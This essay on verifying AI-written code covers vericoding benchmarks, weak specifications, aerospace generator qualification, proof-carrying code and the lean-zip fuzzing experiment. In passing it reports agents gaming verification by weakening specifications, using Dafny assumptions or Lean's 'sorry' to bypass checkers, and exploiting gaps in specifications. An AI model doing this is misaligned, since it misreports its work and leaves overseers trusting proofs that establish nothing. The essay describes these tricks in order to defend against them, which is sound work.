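Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, report that purely symbolic methods still scale poorly to larger problems. They kept the symbolic search but used a language model to suggest what to try next. The search abandons an unfinished program as soon as no completion could be correct. For example, a function that inserts an item into a list must return a list containing that item, so the search abandons any unfinished version that returns an empty list when given an empty list.

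Egolf and Tripakis's best search without a language model solved 22 of 32 small tasks. A model with 32 billion parameters, small by current standards, solved none on its own. The search and the model together solved 30, and Egolf and Tripakis proved all 30 programs correct, 17 automatically and 13 with manual work.

In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues gave the model more to do. A person designs the program's structure, rules break the specification into smaller ones for the individual steps, and the model writes the code for each step. On 57 specifications, Claude was right 80.7% of the time. All four models in the study did better than the existing symbolic tool, which handles only basic assignments and arithmetic.

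In vericoding, the model also chooses the structure. It receives a formal specification and writes a complete program and its proof. If the checker rejects them, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

This shifts the trust from the program's generator to the proof checker. In KIDS, every transformation had to be correct, because a single faulty one could have produced a wrong program. A language model can reason badly or guess without doing harm, as long as the checker rejects invalid proofs. Checkers can have bugs too, and a talk published by Lean (2026), the project behind a popular proof language, describes two precautions. The developers keep the kernel, the part that makes the final check of each proof, small. Other people also write independent kernels, and if two of them disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

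### What the vericoding benchmark measured

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (which checks Rust programs) and 7,141 in Lean. In Dafny and Verus, the program's author supplies hints, such as facts that stay true each time a loop repeats, and an automatic solver fills in the rest of the proof. Lean proofs usually need more steps written out.

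One task is to add two numbers written as lists of bits. The postcondition defines the value of such a list and requires the result's value to equal the sum of the inputs' values. It includes nothing about carrying, so the model has to write code that carries correctly and prove that it does. For most tasks, models had five attempts.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
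|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The usually quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27% combine the results of all nine models. A team could get such results in practice by running every model and keeping whatever the checker accepts. The Lean row leaves out about 4,000 tasks whose weaker specifications allowed more trivial solutions.

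Bursuc and colleagues also report that success at "pure Dafny verification" rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. These figures come from an older benchmark, DafnyBench, which involves less work because its 782 programs already exist and the model only has to restore the missing proof hints. According to the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), 68% was the best single model's result in 2024, whereas 96% is again the share that at least one model solved. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, so the fair comparison is 68% with 89%, which is still a large improvement.

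Newer results are lower because the tasks are harder and the grading is stricter. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests models on 77 classical algorithms, including graph algorithms and advanced data structures. It gives each algorithm the same specification in all three languages, which makes the languages easier to compare.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (8 rounds of repair) | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
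| Gemini-3 Flash (15 rounds of repair) | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

These figures exclude programs that the checker accepted but that did not follow the instructions. In Dafny, excluding them lowered Gemini-3 Flash's figure by about 15 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced both of these models, which had only a few rounds of repair, much less than the 34 days that Rinard's agent had for its compiler.

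A proved program can also be too slow to be useful. *AxDafny* (2026) reports an agent that proved its solutions to 52 of 100 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated those 52 programs into Python and ran the contest's own tests, only 6 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None failed with a wrong answer, though some may have run out of time before reaching every test. Python's slowness may explain part of the result, but the specifications required only correct answers, not speed. KIDS's first queens program had the same problem, and the user spent most of the derivation speeding it up.

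### Three questions behind the word "verified"

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single verification rate mixes up three questions:

- Did the verifier accept the program and its proof?
- Does the proof have to establish anything that the separate, written specification defines?
- Does that specification capture what the user wanted?

In Dafny, a postcondition is a line that starts with the word "ensures". Programmers often define a named condition, such as MaxCorrect, in a specification file and refer to it in a postcondition. To answer the second question, Vempaty and colleagues wrote a quick automatic check that accepts a function if at least one of its postconditions mentions a name defined in the specification file.

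They applied the check to a method that Yue Li, Georg Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes a Dafny program and a tool translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced the method with Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of short programming exercises. The last two columns give shares of the programs that the verifier accepted.

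| Exercises | Accepted by the verifier | Any postcondition | Tied to a named specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

Nearly 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition. The verifier still proved some useful facts about these programs, such as that each function finishes, but it did not prove what the function computes. Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula's prompt had shown the model an example with a list of expected results instead of a postcondition. Dafny assumes such results during the proof and tests them when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of summarising the method with a verification rate, rather than the method itself.

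Most of the code was right. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the ordinary tests. But the evidence that the code was right comes from those tests, and someone who saw only "99.1% verified" would think it came from the proofs.

The 1.9% figure also needs careful interpretation because, as Vempaty and colleagues stress, a postcondition can be meaningful without mentioning a name from the specification file. If a function should double its input, "the result equals 2 × x" is a complete postcondition, but the check rejects it. The check also accepts a named condition that is always true. The 1.9% therefore measures how many programs followed a convention, and the absence of any postcondition in nearly 95% of them is stronger evidence that the proofs were empty. The results also come from only one model, and Vempaty and colleagues did not test how much a different prompt would change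 them.

Their own system, VCG, always follows the convention. Separate agents split up the task, write the specifications, write the code and repair the proofs, and VCG rejects any component that fails the check. Vempaty and colleagues ran the fully verified Rust programs on hidden tests. On one set of exercises, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.5%). On another, from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). Weak specifications, the translation from Dafny to Rust or the tests themselves could have caused the failures. Vempaty and colleagues did not work out how many failures had each cause.

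### Trying wrong answers on a specification

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate a weak specification with the task "return the maximum". The function's postcondition refers to MaxCorrect, as it should, but MaxCorrect requires only that the result be at least 0. A function that always returns 0 meets this condition for the list [5, 3, 7]. Both the verifier and the check for a named specification accept the function.

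VeriContest includes a test, Post2Exe, that can expose this. It turns the postcondition into a small program that checks whether the postcondition allows a proposed answer for a given input. It then tries answers known to be right, which the postcondition should accept, and answers known to be wrong, which it should reject. The table applies the idea to four possible postconditions for the list [5, 3, 7].

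| Postcondition | 7 (right) | 0 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 8 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The result is at least as large as every element | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| The result is an element of the list | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| The result meets both of the last two conditions | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

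The wrong answer 0 exposes the flaw in the first postcondition. The second and third would both look fine if 0 were the only wrong answer tried. The wrong answer 8 exposes the flaw in the second, which has the same gap as the specification that allowed |a| + |b|, and the wrong answer 5 exposes the flaw in the third.

A postcondition must also accept correct answers. The maximum of [−5, −2] is −2, but the first postcondition rejects it. If the list may contain negative numbers, we can prove that the program that returns 0 meets this postcondition, but we can't prove that a correct program does.

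Kodetzki and colleagues specify the same task more carefully. Their program returns a position in the array instead of a value, and no element may be larger than the one at that position. Since the position has to exist, the answer is always an element of the array. Developers can also list the variables that the model may change. Without this limit, a program could satisfy the specification by overwriting the whole array with zeros and returning the first position.

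Vempaty and colleagues ran Post2Exe on VCG's 1,316 VeriContest programs that were fully verified and had also passed the hidden tests. They also checked whether each precondition matched the benchmark's. 535 programs (40.7%) passed both checks. In the other 781, the specification that the proof relied on was faulty even though the code passed its tests, so the user may never notice. If somebody later regenerates the code from the same specification, the new version could be wrong and still pass the verifier.

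Testing a specification with wrong answers can miss a fault, like any other testing, because somebody has to think of the wrong answers that would expose it. Henniger and colleagues require a proof that the specification allows only one output for each input, which catches some of the faults that such tests miss. The condition "the result is at least 0" fails this check because it allows both 0 and 1. But "the result is 0" passes even when it is wrong, and some tasks have several right answers, so a correct specification for them would fail. Another option is to compare the program with a trusted one. *SkillForge* (2026) reports the share of programs that match a reference program separately from the share that the verifier accepts. Such comparisons work well for benchmarks, but someone who asks for new software usually has no reference program.

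### How far a proof prevents overfitting

In the earlier example, only 5 of 10,000 candidate patches were correct, and weak tests let through so many wrong ones that only about 9% of the passing patches were correct. A sound proof checker accepts no program that violates the specification, so if the specification captures the requirement, every accepted program is correct, however many attempts the model needed.

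Now suppose the specification is too weak, and 45 of the wrong candidates satisfy it. If the model can prove all of them, the checker accepts 50 programs, of which 5 are correct. In general, if c is the share of candidates that are correct and w the share that satisfy the specification but not the requirement, then

share of accepted programs that are correct = c / (c + w).

Here that share is 10%, about as low as with the weak tests, and a better proof checker would not raise it. The real share could be lower, because the wrong programs are often easier to prove. A program that returns 0 needs no loop and almost no proof, while one that finds the maximum needs a loop and a fact about the loop that holds on every pass.

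Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions from their benchmark and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. When a specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions, which the researchers counted as correct because they satisfied the specification.

The generator must also be unable to weaken the specification, as Rinard's agent sometimes did, or to switch off the checker. In Dafny, a statement can make the checker assume something false, from which anything can be proved, and Lean lets the word "sorry" stand in for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues searched for these and other tricks before accepting a solution, and stopped the models from editing the specifications. When the same model writes the specification, the code and the proof, as in VCG, someone else has to check the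 specification.

A generator therefore cannot overfit a proof if somebody else fixed the specification beforehand and the checker is sound and cannot be bypassed. The generator can still produce a program that exploits whatever the specification leaves out, such as a forgotten condition or a limit on running time. The guarantee also covers only the proved code, and most programs rely on other code that nobody has proved.

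## Generated flight software: trusting the generator or checking its output

Long before language models could write proofs, aerospace engineers had to decide whether to trust generated code. They could either examine the generator thoroughly enough that nobody needed to check its output, or check every program it wrote. Denney and Fischer note in *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software* that the industry has traditionally examined the generator, and that trust in the output of commercial generators is notoriously hard to achieve.

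### Qualifying the generator

Most airborne software follows a standard called DO-178C, which sets objectives for planning, writing and testing the software. The objectives depend on how much harm a failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). A companion standard, DO-330, covers software tools. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts both as one way, but not the only way, to meet its rules, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

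To qualify a tool is to show that people can rely on its output without checking it. As Rapita Systems, a maker of testing tools, explains, a team must qualify a tool if the team uses it to meet one of DO-178C's objectives and does not verify the result. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* lists three criteria for judging what the tool could do wrong:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
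- Criterion 2: the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the team uses its results to justify cutting back other checks or development steps.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the team does not cut back anything else because of it.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Tool meets | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
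|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator for level A software therefore needs TQL-1, while an ordinary testing tool for the same software needs only TQL-5. The difference makes sense because a generator can create an error, whereas a testing tool can do harm only if the code already contains one.

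The best-known qualified generator is KCG, part of the commercial product SCADE Suite. Engineers describe a control system as a diagram in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, and KCG translates the diagram into C. Aircraft projects have qualified KCG for level A software, which lets them skip reviewing the C code against the diagram. They still have to check that the diagram describes the behaviour they want.

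Qualification takes a lot of work, and some of it has to be repeated. The FAA tells developers to analyse the impact of any change to a qualified tool or its operating environment. The tools used to build or test a generator may need qualification as well. *FTP1009 Rev 6*, an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, says this applies to any tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 if nobody verifies the output of the tools used to build or test it. A proof of the generator, like CompCert's, also applies to only one version.

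Many generators never go through this process. Denney and Fischer report in *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* that NASA was increasingly flying generated code, especially for guidance, navigation and control. The generators were typically unqualified, so engineers still had to test and certify all the code.

### How NASA researchers checked each program

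Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tried to automate part of that work for two generators of their own. AutoFilter writes programs that use the Kalman filter to estimate quantities such as a spacecraft's orientation from noisy sensor readings. AutoBayes writes programs that analyse data, based on a statistical model supplied by the user. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) explains that this model lists the variables in a problem and how they depend on one another. Both generators choose general algorithms, called schemas, from a library written by experts and adapt them to the problem.

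Denney, Fischer and Schumann (2005), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Automated Theorem Provers in Software Certification*, describe how they extended the generators to support safety proofs:

1. The generator writes the program with annotations, which are logical statements about what is true at particular points, such as each time a loop repeats. The annotations are part of the schemas, so an expert writes them once and the generator fills in the details.
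2. A separate tool works backwards through the program and derives proof obligations. If the program is safe, all of these statements are provable.
3. A simplifier shortens the obligations and splits them into smaller ones.
4. An automatic theorem prover tries to prove each one.
5. A proof checker confirms the proofs.

Nobody has to trust the generator or the theorem prover, which are the two largest parts. If the generator writes a false annotation, at least one obligation becomes unprovable. People mainly have to trust the definition of safety, the tool that derives the obligations and the proof checker. The researchers kept the derivation tool simple enough for a person to verify by reading it. An error in the simplifier could also compromise the verification, but people can inspect its rules one at a time.

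One generated loop subtracts a 6 × 6 table of numbers called tmp1 from another called id, and stores the results in tmp2. The researchers wanted to prove that the program never reads a value before setting it. At row i and column j, the loop reads id[i][j] and tmp1[i][j], so the obligation is roughly:

all 36 elements of id and of tmp1 are set, and 0 ≤ i ≤ 5, and 0 ≤ j ≤ 5 ⟹ id[i][j] and tmp1[i][j] are set.

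The statement that all the elements are set comes from annotations on earlier code. If the generator had let j run to 6, the obligation would have been unprovable, because nothing guarantees a value in column 6. Another annotation is that the loop has filled all earlier rows of tmp2, and row i as far as column j − 1. The prover has to show that this remains true after every step. Once the loop ends, later code can rely on all 36 elements of tmp2 being set.

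Denney and colleagues defined five properties:

| Property | What the program must do |
|---|---|
| Array bounds | Stay within the limits of every array |
| Initialisation | Set every variable before reading it |
| Sensor use | Use every sensor reading it receives when computing the estimate |
| Matrix symmetry | Keep certain matrices symmetric |
| Vector norm | Make certain lists of numbers add up to 1 |

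The first two apply to any program, while the others came from the generators' own fields. A Kalman filter, for example, records the uncertainty in its estimates in a matrix that must be symmetric. To help with these proofs, the researchers gave the simplifier a fact from matrix algebra: if A and C are symmetric, so is A + BCBᵀ.

### What the checks found and what they left

The researchers tried the system on four programs of up to 1,157 lines. One came from the attitude control of the Deep Space One spacecraft, one from a simulation of the Space Shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two from the analysis of Hubble telescope images. Together they produced 366 obligations.

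Two of the obligations, one in the Deep Space One program and one in the docking program, were false. Both concerned sensor use, and both failed because the specifications did not use every element of the filter's initial state. The generator had followed the specifications, and someone who knew the mission would have to decide whether the omissions mattered. The checks found no errors made by the generator itself, but four programs are too few to show that it makes none.

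The theorem provers relied heavily on simplification. Without it, they proved only about two-thirds of the tasks, and some of those they failed to prove would have been obvious to a person. For example, changing the diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix leaves it symmetric, but one leading prover failed to show this even for a 2 × 2 matrix, and another failed at 3 × 3. With every simplification switched on, one version of one prover proved all the tasks.

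Denney and colleagues warn against judging such a system by the percentage of obligations it proves. A program is certified for a property only if the prover succeeds on every obligation, so a few hard ones can leave several programs uncertified. Splitting obligations also inflates the percentage. In the docking program, the simplifier split a single array-bounds obligation into 582.

The researchers called the provers the weakest link, because in 2005 few tools could check the provers' work. The one they used, Ivy, had a checker that was itself proved correct. Ivy handled all the array-bounds tasks but only 89.2% of the initialisation tasks and 65.0% of the sensor-use tasks. Languages with small proof checkers, such as Lean, have since made this much less of a problem.

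When a proof failed, people still had to find out whether the program was unsafe, an annotation was wrong or the prover was too weak. The researchers built a browser that linked each obligation to the lines of code behind it. Reviewers also had to check what the five properties did not cover. Denney and Fischer mention two such tasks in *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software*: tracing textbook formulas into the code, and matching physical units and coordinate frames, which often appear in neither the model nor the program. A filter that receives angles in degrees when its formulas expect radians could satisfy all five properties and still point a spacecraft the wrong way.

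Denney and Fischer later built AutoCert, which helps certify code from other generators. *From Design to Implementation* (2013) describes a control-system generator whose annotations cover high-level properties of the engineer's design, so other tools can check more than basic safety.

### Comparing each translation with its source

If the generator's input has an exact meaning, a tool can check the output's whole behaviour against that meaning. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced this idea for a generator that translates the SIGNAL language into C. They argued that proving a generator correct tends to "freeze" its design, because even a small change means redoing the proof. Their tool instead checks the output of each translation. It produces either a proof, which a simple checker confirms, or an example where the two programs behave differently.

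Their example is a program that reads a number, outputs it and counts down to 1 before reading the next. Given 3 and then 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. If p is the previous output, the SIGNAL program requires the next output to be:

- a newly read number, if p ≤ 1
- p − 1, if p > 1.

The C version is a loop that records in a variable whether p ≤ 1, reads a number if so, calculates and writes the output, and stores it as the new p. The tool compares the two programs just after each output. It proves that both start with p = 1, and that if p is the same in both at the start of a round, they produce the same output and so have the same p for the next round. The proof covers every possible input and any number of rounds. If the generator had written p < 1 by mistake, the comparison would fail at p = 1, where the C program would output 0 instead of reading a new number.

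Pnueli and colleagues note that no algorithm can find such a proof for every pair of programs. Their tool could find them because the generator always laid out its C code in the same way, so the tool could locate the matching values. They expected each generator to need its own version of the tool. *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages*, by Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel, describes a fully automatic version that checked C code generated from other design languages.

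### Making the supplier provide the proof

Proof-carrying code requires the supplier of a program, who may be a stranger, to attach a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety policy. It doesn't matter how the program was produced. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied this to code that users want to run inside an operating system's kernel, where a mistake can damage the whole system.

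In their example, the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user's process. An entry contains a tag and, eight bytes later, a data word. The kernel runs the user's code with the address of that user's entry in a register called r0. The code may read both words, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Simplified, the policy is:

readable(r0) ∧ readable(r0 + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⟹ writable(r0 + 8)).

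Suppose a user wants to add 1 to the data word. The code loads the tag and stops if it is zero. Otherwise, it loads the data word, adds 1 and stores the result. Working backwards through these instructions gives the condition under which they are all safe:

readable(r0) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⟹ readable(r0 + 8) ∧ writable(r0 + 8)).

If the code tests the tag, its safety follows from the policy, so the user can prove it and send the proof with the code. Without the test, the code is safe only if the data word is always writable. The policy doesn't guarantee that, so no valid proof exists.

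The kernel works out the condition itself from the code it receives. Otherwise, a dishonest supplier could attach a valid proof of an easier statement, much as a coding agent can weaken a theorem it has trouble proving. Necula adds in *Proof-Carrying Code* that a digital signature would be weaker protection because it shows only who supplied the code, and even trusted people and compilers can make errors or act maliciously. With a proof, the recipient has to trust only the safety policy and a short checking program.

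Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages to pass on. The kernel checked each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and could then run the filter at full speed with no further safety checks. But the early system enforced only a simple policy on which memory a program could use (Appel and Felten, 2001), so a filter that rejected every message would have passed the check.

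### Which method suits a language model

Language models are poorly suited to qualification. Developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement would need its own analysis. That analysis could rule out few changes in behavior, because retraining can change a model's response to any prompt.

A company could get around this by keeping one version of a model for years and removing the randomness from its output. The harder problem is that requests in English have no exact meaning to qualify the model against. Engineers could write the requests in a language with exact meanings, like SCADE's, but KCG already translates that language predictably.

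The criteria for qualifying tools don't exclude language models, because they depend on what errors a tool could cause and whether anybody checks its output, not on how it works. A team could therefore use an unqualified model to write flight software if it reviewed and tested the code as thoroughly as any other code, as NASA's engineers had to with their unqualified generators. The team would then lose much of the time a qualified generator saves.

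Automatic checks can recover some of that time. If a checking tool replaces part of the review of level A code, it falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4, which is much easier to reach than TQL-1. The checker can also stay in use when the model changes.

Proof-carrying code carries over best to AI-written code, because it doesn't require trusting the supplier. In 1996 Necula and Lee called generating proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to its wide use, and language models can now write many such proofs. Translation validation carries over only where the model starts from an exact source, such as a program to be translated into another language or made faster. The model's code won't have a predictable layout, but the model could propose which values in the original and the new code correspond, and a checker could then confirm the match.

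All of these checks need properties that somebody can state exactly. Array bounds and initialisation take little work because a team can define them once and apply them to everything the model writes. Nobody has to write a new specification for each program, so the weak specifications that undermined some vericoding results are less of a danger. However, a program can satisfy both properties and still calculate the wrong answer. Properties such as matrix symmetry are closer to what the program is for, but stating them requires an expert in the field.

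A certificate for the five NASA properties would also give less assurance about a language model's code than about AutoFilter's. AutoFilter could use only algorithms that experts had put in its library, so even the unproved parts of its programs followed expert designs. A language model has no such restriction and can produce a bad algorithm, so reviewers of its code should check more carefully whatever the proofs don't cover.

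At least one supplier to the industry, AdaCore, has chosen to check the output. Its *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises a product that combines AI-written code with formal proof in SPARK, a language designed for verification.

### What regulators have addressed so far

Aviation regulators have written mostly about AI that operates in or around aircraft, which raises different questions from ordinary software written by AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that they cover machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA left generative AI, which includes language models, for a later extension.

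EASA (2026) then invited comments until August on a new edition of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations where the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement does not mention AI-written code. In a paper for a 2026 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA listed AI-based tools for manufacturers among the likely near-term uses of AI. It also warned that AI can be harder to assure than conventional software, partly because its performance depends on its training data.

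Standards bodies are closer to addressing the tools themselves. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists the standards in preparation. The aviation groups EUROCAE and SAE planned to publish a joint AI standard, ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of 2026. A draft international standard on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until rules like these take effect, a developer who follows DO-178C has to treat a language model like any other unqualified generator and verify all its output.

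## A proved program with bugs around it: the lean-zip experiment

zlib is a small compression library, written in C, that programs have used for decades to handle PNG images, web pages and ZIP files. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops the Lean language, had Claude write a version of it in Lean, with machine-checked proofs. The result is called lean-zip. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes four steps:

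1. Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. The Lean version passed the C library's existing tests.
3. Claude proved key properties as theorems, and Lean checked the proofs.
4. Claude began a faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one. This step was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

Claude had no special training in theorem proving and worked with little human guidance.

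### The round-trip theorem

The main theorem concerns what happens when somebody compresses data and then decompresses it. For any string of bytes d and any compression level k,

length(d) < 2³⁰ ⟹ decompress(compress(d, k)) = d.

In words, if d is shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (about one gigabyte), the decompressor returns exactly d and reports no error. No test suite could cover every such d.

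The one-gigabyte limit comes from the proof, not from compression itself. For the proof, Claude gave the program "fuel", a counter that limits how many steps it may take, and one gigabyte was a bound that allowed Claude to complete the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. The program may well work on larger inputs, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

Slides that Lean published in June 2026 show a newer theorem, in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and d may be any length up to it. This condition is more useful because a program that decompresses files from strangers needs a maximum anyway, since a tiny file could otherwise expand until it filled the memory.

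### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem would still hold if compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, even though the data would be no smaller and the output wouldn't be in the zlib format. Like the weak postconditions in some vericoding results, the theorem can be satisfied by useless programs.

A more realistic danger is that the compressor and the decompressor share a mistake. Data in the zlib format ends with an Adler-32 checksum, while the related gzip format uses CRC-32. If Claude had confused the two in both functions, every round trip would succeed, but other programs would reject the files.

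Also requiring the output to follow the format would rule out these cases, but not every useless program. DEFLATE lets a compressor store blocks of data without compressing them. A compressor that always did so would write valid files and satisfy the theorem, but its output would always be slightly larger than its input.

The theorem also covers the decompressor only when it reads output from lean-zip's own compressor. The same data has many valid compressed forms, and in ordinary use a decompressor mostly reads files that other software produced.

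Conformity to the format therefore needs its own evidence:

| Property | Evidence for lean-zip |
|---|---|
| Data survives a round trip in raw DEFLATE, zlib and gzip form | Proofs |
| The Lean version behaves like the C library | The C library's test suite |
| The ZIP archive reader handles headers and sizes correctly | No proofs |

De Moura writes that the test suite confirmed "behavioral equivalence", which a finite set of tests cannot do. Morrison's README for *lean-zip* lists the project's features and known limitations, but no theorems.

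*Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a set of notes for coding agents, shows how a proof of this kind can describe the format itself. The notes don't name lean-zip, though their theorems closely resemble its main one. They use a simple decoder that reads a list of bits. Suppose part of this decoder, f, reads a value v from the bits b and leaves the bits r unread. Then for any further bits s, the proof must establish that

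f(b) = (v, r) ⟹ f(b followed by s) = (v, r followed by s).

Later data cannot change what the decoder has already read, so a proof can work up from single numbers to blocks and then to a whole file. For each compression method, another theorem describes the bits the compressor writes.

The simple decoder then serves as a formal description of the format, but someone still has to compare it with the published standard. Even a careful reader can't settle every case, because the standard leaves some open, as Nayuki points out in *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*. Senjak (2018) had already written a formal specification of DEFLATE by hand in the proof language Coq, along with a verified compressor and decompressor.

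Proofs can also cover individual rules of a format. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean decompressor for a newer format, Zstandard, inspired by lean-zip. Zstandard decodes data by moving through a table of states, each of which stands for one symbol. The standard gives three sample tables, which the programmer used as tests. Language models then proved four facts about every table the program can build:

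- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the right number of states.
- Every move leads to a state that exists.
- For any symbol and any next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

These theorems rule out a trivial pair of functions that leave the data unchanged, which would satisfy a round-trip theorem but have no such table.

### Sixteen fuzzers

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tried to break lean-zip by fuzzing it, which means running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the attempt. Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the C library, then gave the remaining code to a Claude agent. Removing the theorems was meant to keep the agent from learning that the code had been verified and giving up early.

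The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. They attacked compression, two kinds of decompression, and the extraction of three kinds of archive. The agent also wrote 48 hostile files based on known vulnerabilities in zlib. In 105.8 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but they did expose two other faults:

- **A buffer overflow in the Lean runtime**, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. When a program asked to read a huge number of bytes, the runtime miscalculated how much memory it needed and reserved far too little.
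- **A denial of service in lean-zip's archive reader.** The reader trusted the size given in a ZIP file's header, so a 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The runtime miscalculated how much memory to reserve. To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, and the computer keeps only the 23. The runtime then read data into a 23-byte space with almost no limit on the amount.

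The Lean developers fixed the overflow in version 4.29.1, released on 14 April, and added checks to related calculations. The same request now produces an out-of-memory error. Gopinathan reported no fix to the archive reader.

Neither fault was in code that the proofs covered, although the title of Gopinathan's post suggests a bug in the proved program. The clean result for lean-zip's own code is good evidence that the code is safe from memory errors, but much weaker evidence that it is correct. These tools detect crashes and memory errors, so a decompressor that quietly returned the wrong data would have passed. Random testing of compilers with Csmith was a stronger test of correctness because it compared results.

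The round-trip theorem also explains little of the lack of memory faults. It doesn't cover damaged or hostile files, which make up most of a fuzzer's input. Lean protects memory in any ordinary program by requiring either a proof or a run-time check before the code reads from an array. Claude, which hadn't been told about the proofs, attributed the lack of memory faults to Lean's type system in its assessment of the code.

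### Two faults with different remedies

The same unchecked number in a ZIP header could trigger both faults, but preventing them takes different work.

The archive reader had no specification. One could have said, for example, that the reader never requests more bytes than the file contains. Any attempt to prove this would have failed until the programmer added a size check. An overseer can look for such gaps by listing the parts of a program that handle untrusted input and asking which theorem covers each one.

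The overflow was in the trusted base. A proof about lean-zip assumes that reading from a file works, so no further theorem about lean-zip would have exposed the error. Developers had to find it by testing the runtime, and it affected other Lean programs too. The bugs that Csmith exposed in CompCert were also in parts that the compiler's proof didn't cover or assumed were correct.

A later discovery shows how the trusted base can undermine even the proved part of a program. Lean proofs use a function's logical definition, but a running program uses compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a function for which the two gave different results. For a one-byte piece of text at an enormous position, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text.

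Lean has an optional feature that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. The researchers at Trail of Bits used this feature and a bug in one compiled function to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A careful reader would have noticed that the proofs relied on compiled code, because Lean lists this among a proof's assumptions. But a program has to use compiled code when it runs, so a correctly proved program that depended on the faulty function could have given wrong answers until Lean's developers corrected it.

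### How far a small checker helps

Lean's kernel makes the final check on Claude's proofs, so people can accept them without trusting Claude. De Moura describes a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely.

The independent kernels include nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argues that ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding kernel errors, because they are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought to look. Lean runs a public site that tests competing checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

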